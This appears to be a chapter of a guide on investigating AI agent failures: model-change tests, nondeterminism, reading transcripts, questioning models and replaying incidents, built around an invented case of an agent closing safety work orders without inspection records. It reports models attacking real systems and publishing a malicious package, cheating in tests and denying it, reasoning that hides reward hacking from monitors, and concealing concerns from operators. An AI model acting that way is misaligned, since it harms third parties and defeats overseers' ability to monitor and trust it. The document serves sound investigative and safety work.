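The third was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. To choose each token quickly, the serving software used an approximate method to find the most probable candidates. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so the steps could differ on which token was most probable. A deeper bug sometimes made the approximate method return completely wrong candidates. It depended on how many requests the chip was processing together and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work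 once and fail the next time. An earlier workaround had hidden this bug for months. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a slight loss of efficiency.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of dated notices, shows how the company's understanding of the problem changed as it worked. On September 9 the company announced that it had resolved two separate bugs. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second bug.

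Checking the model file's hash would have revealed none of this. Fixed prompts would have had a better chance, provided engineers sent them to each server separately and repeated them under normal load. An isolated network usually has fewer servers and only one kind of chip, so errors like the first are less likely there. But it also has far fewer users to notice a pattern, and Anthropic said that detailed user reports helped it isolate the bugs.

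### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Investigators often rerun a prompt to see whether the model has changed. They usually set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, to zero. The software then always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical answers.

Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes asking an open-weight Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 responses began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each token depends on the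 ones before it, so a small difference can grow into a different answer.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it cancels the two large numbers first, it gets 0.1. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The answer to one person's request can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The effect is usually tiny, but it can change which token the model chooses when two are almost equally probable.

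Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that their order stayed fixed, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, work that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the fixed order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for SGLang, a widely used serving program. In one set of 50 trials, the normal mode produced 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode produced one.

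A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that anyone changed the model. A deterministic mode makes later experiments easier to repeat, but it cannot recreate the original sessions exactly unless somebody recorded the batch sizes. In an agent, one different token may lead to a different tool call, which can matter more than a reworded sentence.

### Model equality testing

An investigator without access to the files can compare the deployed model's answers with those of a reference copy. Because answers vary by chance, the comparison requires many answers and a statistical test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test that needs only the text of the answers (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024).

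The test starts from the null hypothesis that both systems are equally likely to give any particular answer to a given prompt. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia. They set the temperature to 1, limited answers to 50 tokens, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each system.

The test then compares answers to the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same token. If the systems are identical, two answers from different systems should match about as often as two from the same system. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, measures any shortfall:

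average matches within the reference answers + average matches within the deployed answers − 2 × average matches between the two groups.

If answers within each group match at 20 positions on average and answers from different groups match at 14, the statistic is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. It would be zero if answers from different groups also matched at 20 positions.

To judge whether 12 is large, the investigator mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give a result as high as the real one, the investigator rejects the null hypothesis, which limits false alarms to about 5 per cent. The test can also miss real changes. Its median detection rate, or power, was 77.4 per cent across several kinds of compression and watermarking (hidden statistical marks that identify text as a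 model's). A typical altered model would pass about once in four or five attempts, so a single pass does not show that a deployment is unaltered.

Gao and colleagues applied the test, with a stricter 1 per cent limit on false alarms, to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed more than a different model's answers would have. Prompts about programming and general instructions exposed more differences than the Wikipedia passages did, so the utility could usefully include invented work orders in its test.

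Later results on compression are less encouraging. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test's detection rate for a smaller compressed model stayed below 20 per cent and was usually near 5 per cent, no better than its false-alarm rate. Model size may explain part of the conflict with the earlier results. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* applied a different method to answers that Gao and colleagues had published. That method detected compression almost perfectly in a Llama model with 70 billion weights but did little better than chance on one with 8 billion.

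The test also reacts to changes in anything that affects the answers. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ran it on unchanged models while varying the system prompt, the temperature and the documents supplied with each question. It raised an alarm in 29 of 30 trials. These are false alarms for a customer who only wants to know whether a reseller has swapped the model, but an investigator would also want to know about an altered system prompt, though the test cannot identify it as the cause.

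Fang and colleagues designed their own test to be unaffected by such changes. It uses questions about obscure facts that a model answers consistently, sometimes wrongly, but that other models often answer differently. One question is about the boiling point of the chemical hexamethyldisilazane. Under the same varied settings, the test detected all 60 substitutions of another model and raised no false alarms in 30 trials. In a separate trial, it did not flag any of the nine compressed versions, so it is poorly suited to detecting compression.

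If a deployment passes the factual test but fails model equality testing, it is probably running the right model with different settings or lower precision, though a light fine-tune might produce the same pattern. On an isolated network, the utility could run both sets of prompts itself and release only the answers, which contain nothing about its substations.

### Comparing token probabilities

Token probabilities carry more information than the output text, because they show how likely the model was to produce other tokens instead. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The test repeats this request several times on each of two dates, or on each of two systems, and averages the log probability for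 each token. The test statistic is the average difference between the two sets of averages. Randomly reshuffling the responses between the two groups again shows how large a difference chance could produce.

They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. It scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one about 92 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for model equality testing. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with every method they tried. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

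Only 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities. This matters less to the utility, which runs the model itself and can configure its software to report the probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for services that return only text. It uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have almost equal probability. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token even after a small change to the model, so they cannot reveal the change. When two tokens are nearly tied, even a very small change can switch which one the model outputs. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests, but someone must have found these prompts and recorded the model's answers before the change,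 so it cannot help an investigator who has no such baseline.

### When the customer has fine-tuned the model

Most of these comparisons stop being useful once the customer fine-tunes the model, because a sensitive test will detect the changes from fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on computer code also changed its continuations of Wikipedia passages enough for their test to detect. An unauthorised change could therefore go unnoticed because the customer would attribute the difference to the fine-tuning.

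The right reference is the version of the fine-tuned model that the customer accepted. The operator should keep a copy, along with its hashes and a set of baseline answers and token probabilities. Repeating the fine-tuning later is a poor substitute because the new weights will probably differ slightly from the old ones, and a test that can detect one step of training may also detect that difference.

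If both the original and the fine-tuned model are available, their differences can help to show what the fine-tuning taught. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, give both models the same ordinary web text. At each position they compare the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities:

difference for a token = its score in the fine-tuned model − its score in the original.

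Researchers record the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of about 30,000 positions in web text, then list the tokens that appear most often. The list can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning even if the text is unrelated to it.

A demanding trial used a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards, and then to hide them. One belief was that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. The words "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, were near the top of the list, and the whole list pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. Spanish and multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

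Kocher and colleagues could match words to beliefs because they already knew all 52 beliefs. An investigator would start with only the words, and a word like "chocolate" suggests a topic to test but doesn't show what the model does with it. The method also needs scores for the whole vocabulary, which public services rarely provide, and both models must split text into tokens the same way. An operator with both models' weights can meet these conditions, and it can run the comparison inside its own network and send out only the list of words.

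### The line about Friday

The utility's administrator hashes the model file, and the result matches the provider's. The server has no LoRA file, and the serving software loads the weights at their original precision. The contractor evidently adapted the agent by writing instructions, without changing the weights, so the provider's copy is the same model and the utility does not need the more demanding tests.

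The live system prompt has one line that was not in the version the contractor delivered. This line requires the agent to close overdue work orders by Friday. The change log shows that one of the utility's planners added it to reduce a backlog. The line makes no exception for safety orders and gives no guidance on missing inspection records.

This is a plausible cause, but the log cannot confirm it. The planner added the line before the first of the 2,000 audited sessions, so there is no earlier period for comparison. The agent also worked under the same line in 1,986 of those sessions without closing a safety order improperly. Even if the line contributed, something else must have differed in the other 14, even if it was only that an overdue order had no record. Proof will require an experiment that removes only the line. The provider can run it on its own copy of the model, but must start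 from the live prompt, because the agent was not following the version in the contractor's files.

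## Reading the record and questioning the model

The utility's investigators now know that the model is the one the provider delivered and that a planner added a line about Friday to its instructions. They do not know what happened in the 14 sessions. Before they run experiments, they need a list of explanations worth testing, and the transcripts are the easiest place to look for them.

### Building a timeline

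Each of the 14 transcripts is about as long as a novel and mostly routine. It helps to find the harmful act first, here closing the order, and work back through the steps that led to it. The reader then goes through the session from the start and writes a numbered line for each action, with the time, what the agent did, what came back and what the model wrote just before. Anthropic labels each passage of reasoning with the number of the action that follows it, so that people discussing the session know they mean the same moment.

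The reader marks the decision points on this timeline, where the agent could reasonably have done something else. A session at the utility might have three: whether to look for an inspection record, how to interpret the reply, and whether to close the order. Beside each one, the reader notes what the model had in its input by then, because someone who knows that no inspector visited the substation can easily forget that the agent didn't have that information. The timeline should also show every point where the software summarised earlier messages, since a summary may have left out the rule about inspections.

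It helps to hide the model's reasoning on a first pass and read only its actions and replies. Anthropic's monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's explanations for them, and a persuasive explanation can sway people too.

Before settling on an explanation, the investigators should write down all the plausible ones and what each would leave behind:

- If the agent never checked, there will be no query to the inspection database before the closure.
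- If it mistook an error for a clean result, the database's own log will show an error where the transcript shows an empty list.
- If it had lost the rule, the rule will be missing from its input at that point, or survive only as a vague phrase in a summary.
- If it gave the Friday deadline priority, its reasoning will probably mention both the deadline and the rule.
- If it understood the rule and ignored it, its reasoning may note the missing record and offer a thin excuse, or there may be no reasoning at all.

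A model that misjudged its priorities and a model that ignored a rule can produce almost the same transcript, so reading it will not always show which happened. But listing the possible explanations beforehand makes it harder to interpret the transcript to fit a favourite theory.

### What the written reasoning adds

Most of the hypotheses in an investigation come from the chain of thought, because actions show what an agent did but seldom why. For example, in one of the incidents that Anthropic assessed alongside the Mythos 5 case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company during a cybersecurity exercise because the company's name nearly matched that of its fictional target. From the actions alone, an investigator would probably guess that the model took the company for part of a simulation. Its reasoning shows that it had noticed the website and its users were real, but assumed the company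 was part of the exercise because it could reach the site and the names matched. This changes the remedy from giving the model clearer signs of what is real to setting clearer limits on what it may touch.

Investigators often have to do without this reasoning. Many commercial services hide it or return only a summary, and some models determine how much they write before each action. When the UK AI Security Institute studied cheating in its cybersecurity tests, Opus 4.7 rarely produced any reasoning for the specific action that counted as cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* leaves GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of reasoning because the institute lacked full access to what they wrote. Investigators can sometimes get access by agreement with the developer. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, with its reasoning visible, under an unpaid agreement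 with Anthropic. The utility runs its own model and can save everything the model writes, unless the contractor's software discards the reasoning.

Without the reasoning, investigators can still learn a good deal from the sequence of actions, the replies, the messages to staff and any notes the agent saved in files. If the agent searched for the same inspection under two or three other numbers before closing the order, it had almost certainly noticed that the record was missing. If it closed the order at once, it may have overlooked the gap or disregarded it, and investigators cannot tell which from the actions alone. Running the model again from that point produces new reasoning and does not recover the original.

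### Mythos 5 on the real internet

The fullest public example of reading a transcript this way comes from a test in which the provider owned the model and held every record. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where the model could look. Because of a misconfiguration, the model could in fact reach the internet.

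The session ran to 1,881 actions. The model reached the real internet at action 30. A document in the exercise indicated that the fictional company's staff would install a software package that did not yet exist. By action 69, the model planned to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It spent more than a thousand actions trying to get an account there, including looking for an email address and a phone number, and for money to pay for one.

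The model published the package at around action 1,400, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that routinely scan new packages. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

In its reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. It doubted this most clearly at action 81, when the defences on PyPI's registration page led it to write that the site "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on real people's software and not acceptable, but then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our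 cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its reasons were that it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates and that the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct. When the security firms' scanners installed the package, the model treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

### Anthropic's change of mind

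Anthropic published that first account on July 30, a week after it began searching its records. The company criticised how far the model had gone, but accepted that the model believed PyPI was part of the simulation. It described the three incidents it had found by then as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test.

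On September 9, Anthropic withdrew the strong version of that claim. It wrote that it should not have been so definite about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and said it made the error because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

One simple test greatly weakened the first account. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the session, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of them to be real. In its reasoning during the original session, the model clearly treated the evidence as a sign of the real internet for about 1 per cent of actions, described what it saw as part of the simulation for 72 per cent, and did not raise the question for 27 per cent.

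The comparison is not quite like for like, because the separate copies were asked a direct question, while the original model was busy with a task and nobody had asked it anything. That could explain the 27 per cent, but not the 72 per cent in which the model did take a position. Unlike the copies, the original model had also read the instruction that there was no internet, which gave it a genuine reason to expect a simulation. So the test is good evidence that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs, and that something in its long session pushed it towards the wrong reading. It does not establish that the model knew the truth and wrote something else.

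Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It attributed the behavior to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. Edited replays of the session supported this view, and readings of the model's activations supported it weakly. The model also never systematically tested whether the internet was real, and in five places it responded to signs that it was real by noting that its next step would work either way.

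This result is hard to classify as misalignment or a mistake, because the distinction depends on what the model knew. Anthropic calls the behaviour misalignment, although it could not show that Mythos 5 plainly knew it was attacking real systems. An investigator at the utility may find a similar case, such as an agent that always finds a reason to think the inspection has probably taken place. It is safest for an early report to record what the model wrote and did, and to avoid the word "believed" until other evidence supports it.

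### Stopping the transcript to ask a question

Investigators can also question the model. They cut the transcript off at a point of interest, add a message from a person, and let the model answer, repeating this many times because the answers vary. The model receives the same text it had during the session, so this is the closest thing to interrupting it at that moment. The tools can stay disconnected, so the provider could question its own copy of the utility's model using only the logs.

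The copy being questioned has to be the same model that took the logged actions. Anthropic warns that a model may answer differently about another model's actions than about its own. The log also has to be complete. If the original reasoning is missing, the model will explain its actions from the remaining text, and the explanation may be made up.

Anthropic used this method heavily on Mythos 5, and the answers depended greatly on when and how it asked. The researchers paused the session at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to about 88 per cent of answers. This had fallen to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. It then jumped to about 40 per cent right after the software summarised the earlier part of the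 session to save space. An investigator who asked only when the model published the package would have concluded that it never considered the possibility of harm.

Other changes had smaller effects. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers immediately after a dangerous action and in 17 per cent after other actions, which weakly suggests rationalisation. When the researchers presented the question as a private note that no operator would read, acknowledgement rose from 13 to 27 per cent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back such concerns when writing to people. The promise of privacy could also suggest to the model that it has something to confess. On either reading, the 13 per cent was not a fixed measure of what the model believed.

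General questions such as "What's going on?" and pointed questions about the real internet also drew different answers. With Opus 4.7, the form of the question mattered even more. When asked whether it had authorisation to access the company's system, the model answered yes 75 per cent of the time and never answered no. When asked to divide its confidence among three descriptions of the system, it assigned an average of 25 per cent to the description of a real company with no connection to the exercise. When researchers followed the first question by asking who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that the authorisation did not cover such a system.

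That last result may show less than it seems to, because the follow-up nearly gave the model the answer, and models tend to agree with a questioner who seems to have found a fault. The result still suggests that the model could work out the limits of its permission once somebody raised the matter. Anthropic found that the matter hardly ever came up in the model's reasoning unprompted.

Pressing Mythos 5 had the opposite effect. When it admitted some chance of harm, often with a hedge such as "10 per cent", researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7 per cent. Two contradictory answers cannot both honestly report the same belief, so the contradiction is informative even though neither answer is reliable.

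Another model in the same assessment, an unreleased research model, often gave answers that did not predict its conduct. Researchers asked it whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it indicated that it would not, but in 210 of those 225 cases it continued the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

Anyone using this method needs enough answers to tell a real shift from chance. With 20 answers to each wording, 13 and 27 per cent would be about three and five acknowledgements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hundred independent answers to each would usually be enough. But answers from a single pause point tend to resemble one another, so it is better to ask a few times at many points than hundreds of times at one. Anthropic used other language models to classify the answers and could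 not check all of them by hand, so it has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

### Models that do not own up

Self-reports are a problem with other models too, though Mythos 5 might be an unusual case. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It defined cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its explicit rules to reach the goal. Every model in the study tried to cheat at least some of the time. When AISI later asked the models about suspicious or prohibited actions, they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

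Some of those answers may be honest, since a model that misunderstood the rules would sincerely describe its action as permitted. AISI allows for this and uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive. Either way, an investigator cannot rule out cheating because the model denies it.

Models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI concluded that neither self-reports nor the chain of thought is enough on its own to detect cheating. But the utility has already detected its 14 closures, and these methods can still help explain them, even if they miss many other cases.

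A sincere answer does not guarantee good conduct either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a separate incident, which occurred in AISI's own tests in July. In simulated repeats, Mythos 5 often carried out the attack even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. The utility agent's ability to recite the inspection rule perfectly is therefore no evidence that it follows the rule.

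### Training a model to leave things out

A model's chain of thought is informative partly because developers have mostly not trained its content directly. If they do, the model may stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, measures this effect. To estimate what happens when training acts on the chain of thought, Google analysed a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. It looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by a shortcut its trainers did not intend. Over the run, terms associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone monitoring only that text would have seen an improvement. But features that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 per cent more common in the solutions, and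 the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Google removed what it calls "thought visibility" in a comparable run, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decrease. The figures come from one small run, and another model might respond more or less strongly. At the end, the reasoning still included mentions of nearly two thirds of the shortcuts. An investigator should ask the provider whether training ever rewarded or penalised the model's reasoning, because the answer affects how much can be inferred from what the reasoning leaves out. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, and nobody knew this when Google released it because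 the test for this ability did not exist yet.

### How much weight to give each statement

The table applies to a model whose reasoning has not been under that kind of pressure. If the reasoning has been, the model's silence and excuses are even weaker evidence.

| What the model wrote | Weight | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Before the act, a note of the rule, the risk or the missing record | High, as evidence that it had the information | Whether the note concerns this order and was still in the input when the agent acted |
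| Before the act, a reason why the act is acceptable | Low as fact, high as a hypothesis to test | Whether the tool results support the reason |
| No mention of the problem | Very low | What the agent looked up, and what it did with the reply |
| Afterwards, the same answer to neutral questions at many points and in several wordings | Moderate | Whether the agent's actions agree with it |
| Afterwards, an admission in reply to a leading question | Low | Whether a neutral question produces it too |
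| Afterwards, a denial or a claim of permission | Low | The instructions and the permissions themselves |

An unprompted note that an action would break a rule deserves the most weight, because nobody suggested it and it does not help the model to continue. At action 82, for example, Mythos 5 remarked that a real upload would not be acceptable. This shows that the model had the relevant standard available, whatever it then concluded about the facts.

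Anthropic found that it had trusted written reasoning too much, but it still trusts chain of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods. Its reason is that researchers have the most experience interpreting them, whereas edited replays and readings of activations are sensitive to technical details and leave more room for interpretation. This experience doesn't make the text more accurate, but it matters because a method is of little use if people misread its results.

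Google DeepMind's safety researchers make a stronger argument in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*: on a sufficiently hard task, a model needs its chain of thought to work out the answer, so the relevant information has to be somewhere in it. This does not guarantee that people can understand the text, but the researchers add that models tend to reason in ordinary language because they learned from so much of it. A model that had to plan a long deception would therefore probably leave traces of the plan in its chain of thought.

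The argument is weakest for easy acts. Mythos 5 took more than a thousand steps to get a malicious package onto PyPI, and its reasoning shows the plan in detail. But a model can close a work order with one tool call, without writing anything about it. The utility can therefore expect its transcripts to be much better at revealing an elaborate scheme than at explaining a careless or indifferent tool call.

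### Fourteen closures on paper

In the invented case, the agent queried the inspection database in all 14 sessions. In one, the database timed out and the contractor's software passed the model an empty list, so that closure looks like a mistake. In the other 13, the database correctly returned no record.

The reasoning before the closure mentions Friday in nine of those 13 sessions. In four of those nine, it also mentions that the rule requires a record, then assumes the inspector was slow to file it. The other four of the 13 sessions contain no reasoning immediately before the closure.

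The agent's reasoning mentions the Friday deadline in nine of the 13 sessions where it broke the rule. The investigators also find 20 ordinary sessions in which an overdue safety order had no record and the agent left it open, and the reasoning mentions Friday in 12 of them. The rates, 69 and 60 per cent, are too close to tell apart with so few sessions, so the mentions are not strong evidence against the planner's line.

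The provider then pauses its copy of the model just before each of the 13 closures and asks it, in several wordings, what the utility requires before anyone may close the order. Nearly every answer gives the rule correctly, so the rule probably had not dropped out of the input, which was one of the explanations on the list. The answers don't show whether the model would have left the orders open without the line about Friday. To find that out, the investigators have to reproduce the failure in a copy of the agent.

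## Reproducing the failure on a replica

Investigators can explain a failure much more easily if they can reproduce it, because they can then watch each step and vary the conditions. The utility's provider has a copy of the right model but still has to rebuild the rest of the system around it. NASA's engineers had a similar task in 1997, when a lander on Mars kept restarting and they had to make the same software fail on Earth.

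### Mars Pathfinder's resets

Mars Pathfinder landed on July 4, 1997, and its computer began to reset itself during its work on the surface. Glenn Reeves, who led the lander's software team, wrote in *What really happened on Mars?* (1997) that a reset lost none of the data already collected but cancelled the rest of the day's commands, delaying that work until the next day.

One processor ran all of the lander's tasks, running the most urgent first. Eight times a second, a scheduling task set up an exchange of data with the instruments, and a distribution task passed on the results. If the distribution task had not finished on time, the scheduling task reported an error and the computer restarted. The engineers therefore knew which task was late, but not what had delayed it.

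The team had deliberately left a tool in the flight software that recorded the software's activity in detail, but it produced more data than the lander could send to Earth. In the laboratory, where this limit did not apply, they ran the same activities over and over with the tool recording. The software was already set to stop and save the recording when this error occurred. The failure appeared in less than 18 hours. *Priority Inversion*, Reeves's 1999 version of the account, adds that the team also diagnosed the fault and identified the likely correction within that time.

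The fault was a priority inversion, in which an urgent task has to wait for less important ones. On Pathfinder, a low-priority task that handled weather data took a lock, which lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. Medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it could release the lock. The distribution task then needed the same lock. It had a higher priority than the medium-priority tasks, but it could not continue until the weather task released the lock, and the weather task could not run until the medium-priority tasks had finished. The scheduler ran next, detected that the distribution task was unfinished and reported the error.

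The usual remedy is priority inheritance. A task that holds a lock temporarily takes the priority of the most urgent task waiting for it, so medium-priority tasks can no longer interrupt it. Pathfinder's operating system offered this as an option, which its supplier, Wind River, had left off by default to save time. One setting turned it on for every lock of that kind, so the team asked Wind River to analyse the side effects and tested the change extensively before sending it to Mars.

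Spacecraft engineers have a rule, "test as you fly", that a system should be tested in the same form and under the same conditions as in its mission. Reeves's version is "test what you fly and fly what you test", which is why the recording tool stayed on board. The conditions were harder to match. The fault appeared only when the lander was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were very busy. Before launch, the team tested up to the best data rates it expected, but the rates on Mars were higher.

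The engineers had seen the problem before landing but could not reproduce it. They gave it low priority because they were busy with the landing software and knew that the lander could recover from a reset. Reeves defends that decision, and the resets caused only delays. But the fault remained even though they could not reproduce it. If a replica runs without failing, the investigator may not have put it under enough load.

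### Restoring an AI system

Reproducing an AI agent's failure starts with restoring the conditions it ran under. The replica should use the versions of the model, serving software, settings and tools named in the logs, and the system prompt used in deployment, including the planner's line about Friday. The files, database and clock should be reset to the start of the session. If an inspector has filed a missing record since then, an agent working from today's database will find it and have no reason to repeat the failure. Similarly, an agent that reads Monday's date may treat a Friday deadline differently.

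The replica must have no connection to the live system, because otherwise a closure made in an experiment could also happen in the live system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after its July 2026 incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume around the end of September, after the institute had tightened controls on internet access.

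Investigators then replay the transcript without letting the model generate anything new. Software feeds the recorded messages and tool results through the replica in order, and the investigators check that the model's input matches the log token by token. If the log includes token probabilities, those should also match closely. A mismatch usually means that the replica is missing something, such as a line of text that the scaffolding adds. Finding the problem at this stage avoids running hundreds of experiments on a faulty replica.

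Next, they stop the replay just before the failure and let the model continue. Repeating this many times is called resampling. The model may not repeat its original actions, and if it does something new, the recorded replies no longer fit. For example, if it looks up a different work order, the replica has to supply an answer, which a restored copy of the database can do for any query.

The replica cannot call some services again, such as those the utility's agent may have used to message a crew leader or order a part from a supplier. If the agent makes exactly the same request, the replica can return the recorded reply, and a small program can handle requests that have standard answers. For less predictable requests, another language model can write the replies, as in Petri, a tool published by Anthropic. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026),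 Petri simulates entire cybersecurity exercises, so nothing the tested model does can affect a real service. However, the simulating model may contradict itself or send replies that no real supplier would write.

Finally, the agent runs from the start of a session with only its original task. This is the most complete test. The records that the utility has lent the provider are enough for a replay, but in a full run the agent may look up any work order, so the replica needs the whole database. The utility may therefore prefer to carry out full runs on its own premises.

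### What the two failure rates mean

A replay from a decision point measures how often the model fails once it is in a particular situation. A full rerun also measures how often it gets there. If all such situations are alike, the two are related as follows:

failure rate per session = share of sessions that reach the situation × failure rate in that situation.

The utility's provider chooses one of the 13 failed sessions in which the database correctly returned no inspection record. It restores the session up to that reply and lets the model continue from there 60 times. The model closes the safety order in 18 of the 60 runs (30 per cent). Allowing for chance, the true rate at that point is probably between 20 and 43 per cent. The closure was therefore not a rare event, although the model usually leaves the order open when given the same input.

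The 30 per cent is the failure rate in replays of this one session, not across all the agent's sessions. The audit found a rate of only 0.7 per cent because most sessions never involve an overdue safety order without a record. The 30 per cent may not apply to similar situations in other sessions either, since the provider picked this session because it had failed, and something in it may have made failure unusually likely. Replaying the other failed sessions, and the 20 ordinary ones in which the agent left such an order open, would show how much the rate varies.

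The point where a replay starts also affects the result. If the provider had started after the model wrote that the inspector was probably slow to file, the model would have tended to build on that excuse. Anthropic warns that when a replay starts late in a session, some of the misbehaviour may only continue what is already in the transcript. It is best to start just after the agent received the information it needed and before it wrote anything about it, and then to try an earlier point as well.

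Replays can also show that the recorded session was unusual. In one incident that Anthropic assessed, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was a real company. When Anthropic resampled from the same point, the model stopped in only about 5.5 per cent of the continuations. Someone who read only the original transcript would probably overestimate how careful the model is in that situation.

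### How many runs are enough

If each run fails independently with probability p, the probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The utility's agent failed in 14 of 2,000 sessions, so p is 0.007. The investigators therefore need 427 full runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, because 0.993⁴²⁷ is just under 0.05.

| Failure rate per run | Runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure |
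|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 9 |
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.7 per cent | 427 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

At 150,000 tokens a session, 427 runs would use about 64 million tokens and produce only about three failures on average. Nine replays from the right decision point give the same chance of seeing a failure, and each needs only a short continuation. Investigators therefore usually experiment with replays and keep full runs for checking the conclusions. As an intermediate option, they can rerun the tasks of the failed sessions from the start. The missing record would probably come up again in most of these runs, so failures should be far more common than in sessions chosen at random.

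The figure of 427 runs is uncertain, because 14 failures in 2,000 sessions are compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 to 1.2 per cent. At 0.4 per cent, the investigators would need about 750 runs. One of the 14 failures followed a database timeout. A replica can reproduce that failure only if its database times out too, so the investigators may have to cause a timeout on purpose.

Suppose instead that the investigators carry out n runs and see no failures. The true rate could still be above zero, but a high rate would have made such a clean result unlikely. A common convention is to rule out any rate that would have given a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

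(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If the replica fails independently with probability p on each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. That chance falls to about 5 per cent when pn is about 3, so n clean runs rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the replica's failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. The auditors found a rate of 0.7 per cent in the live agent, so 300 clean runs would not show that the replica behaves differently.

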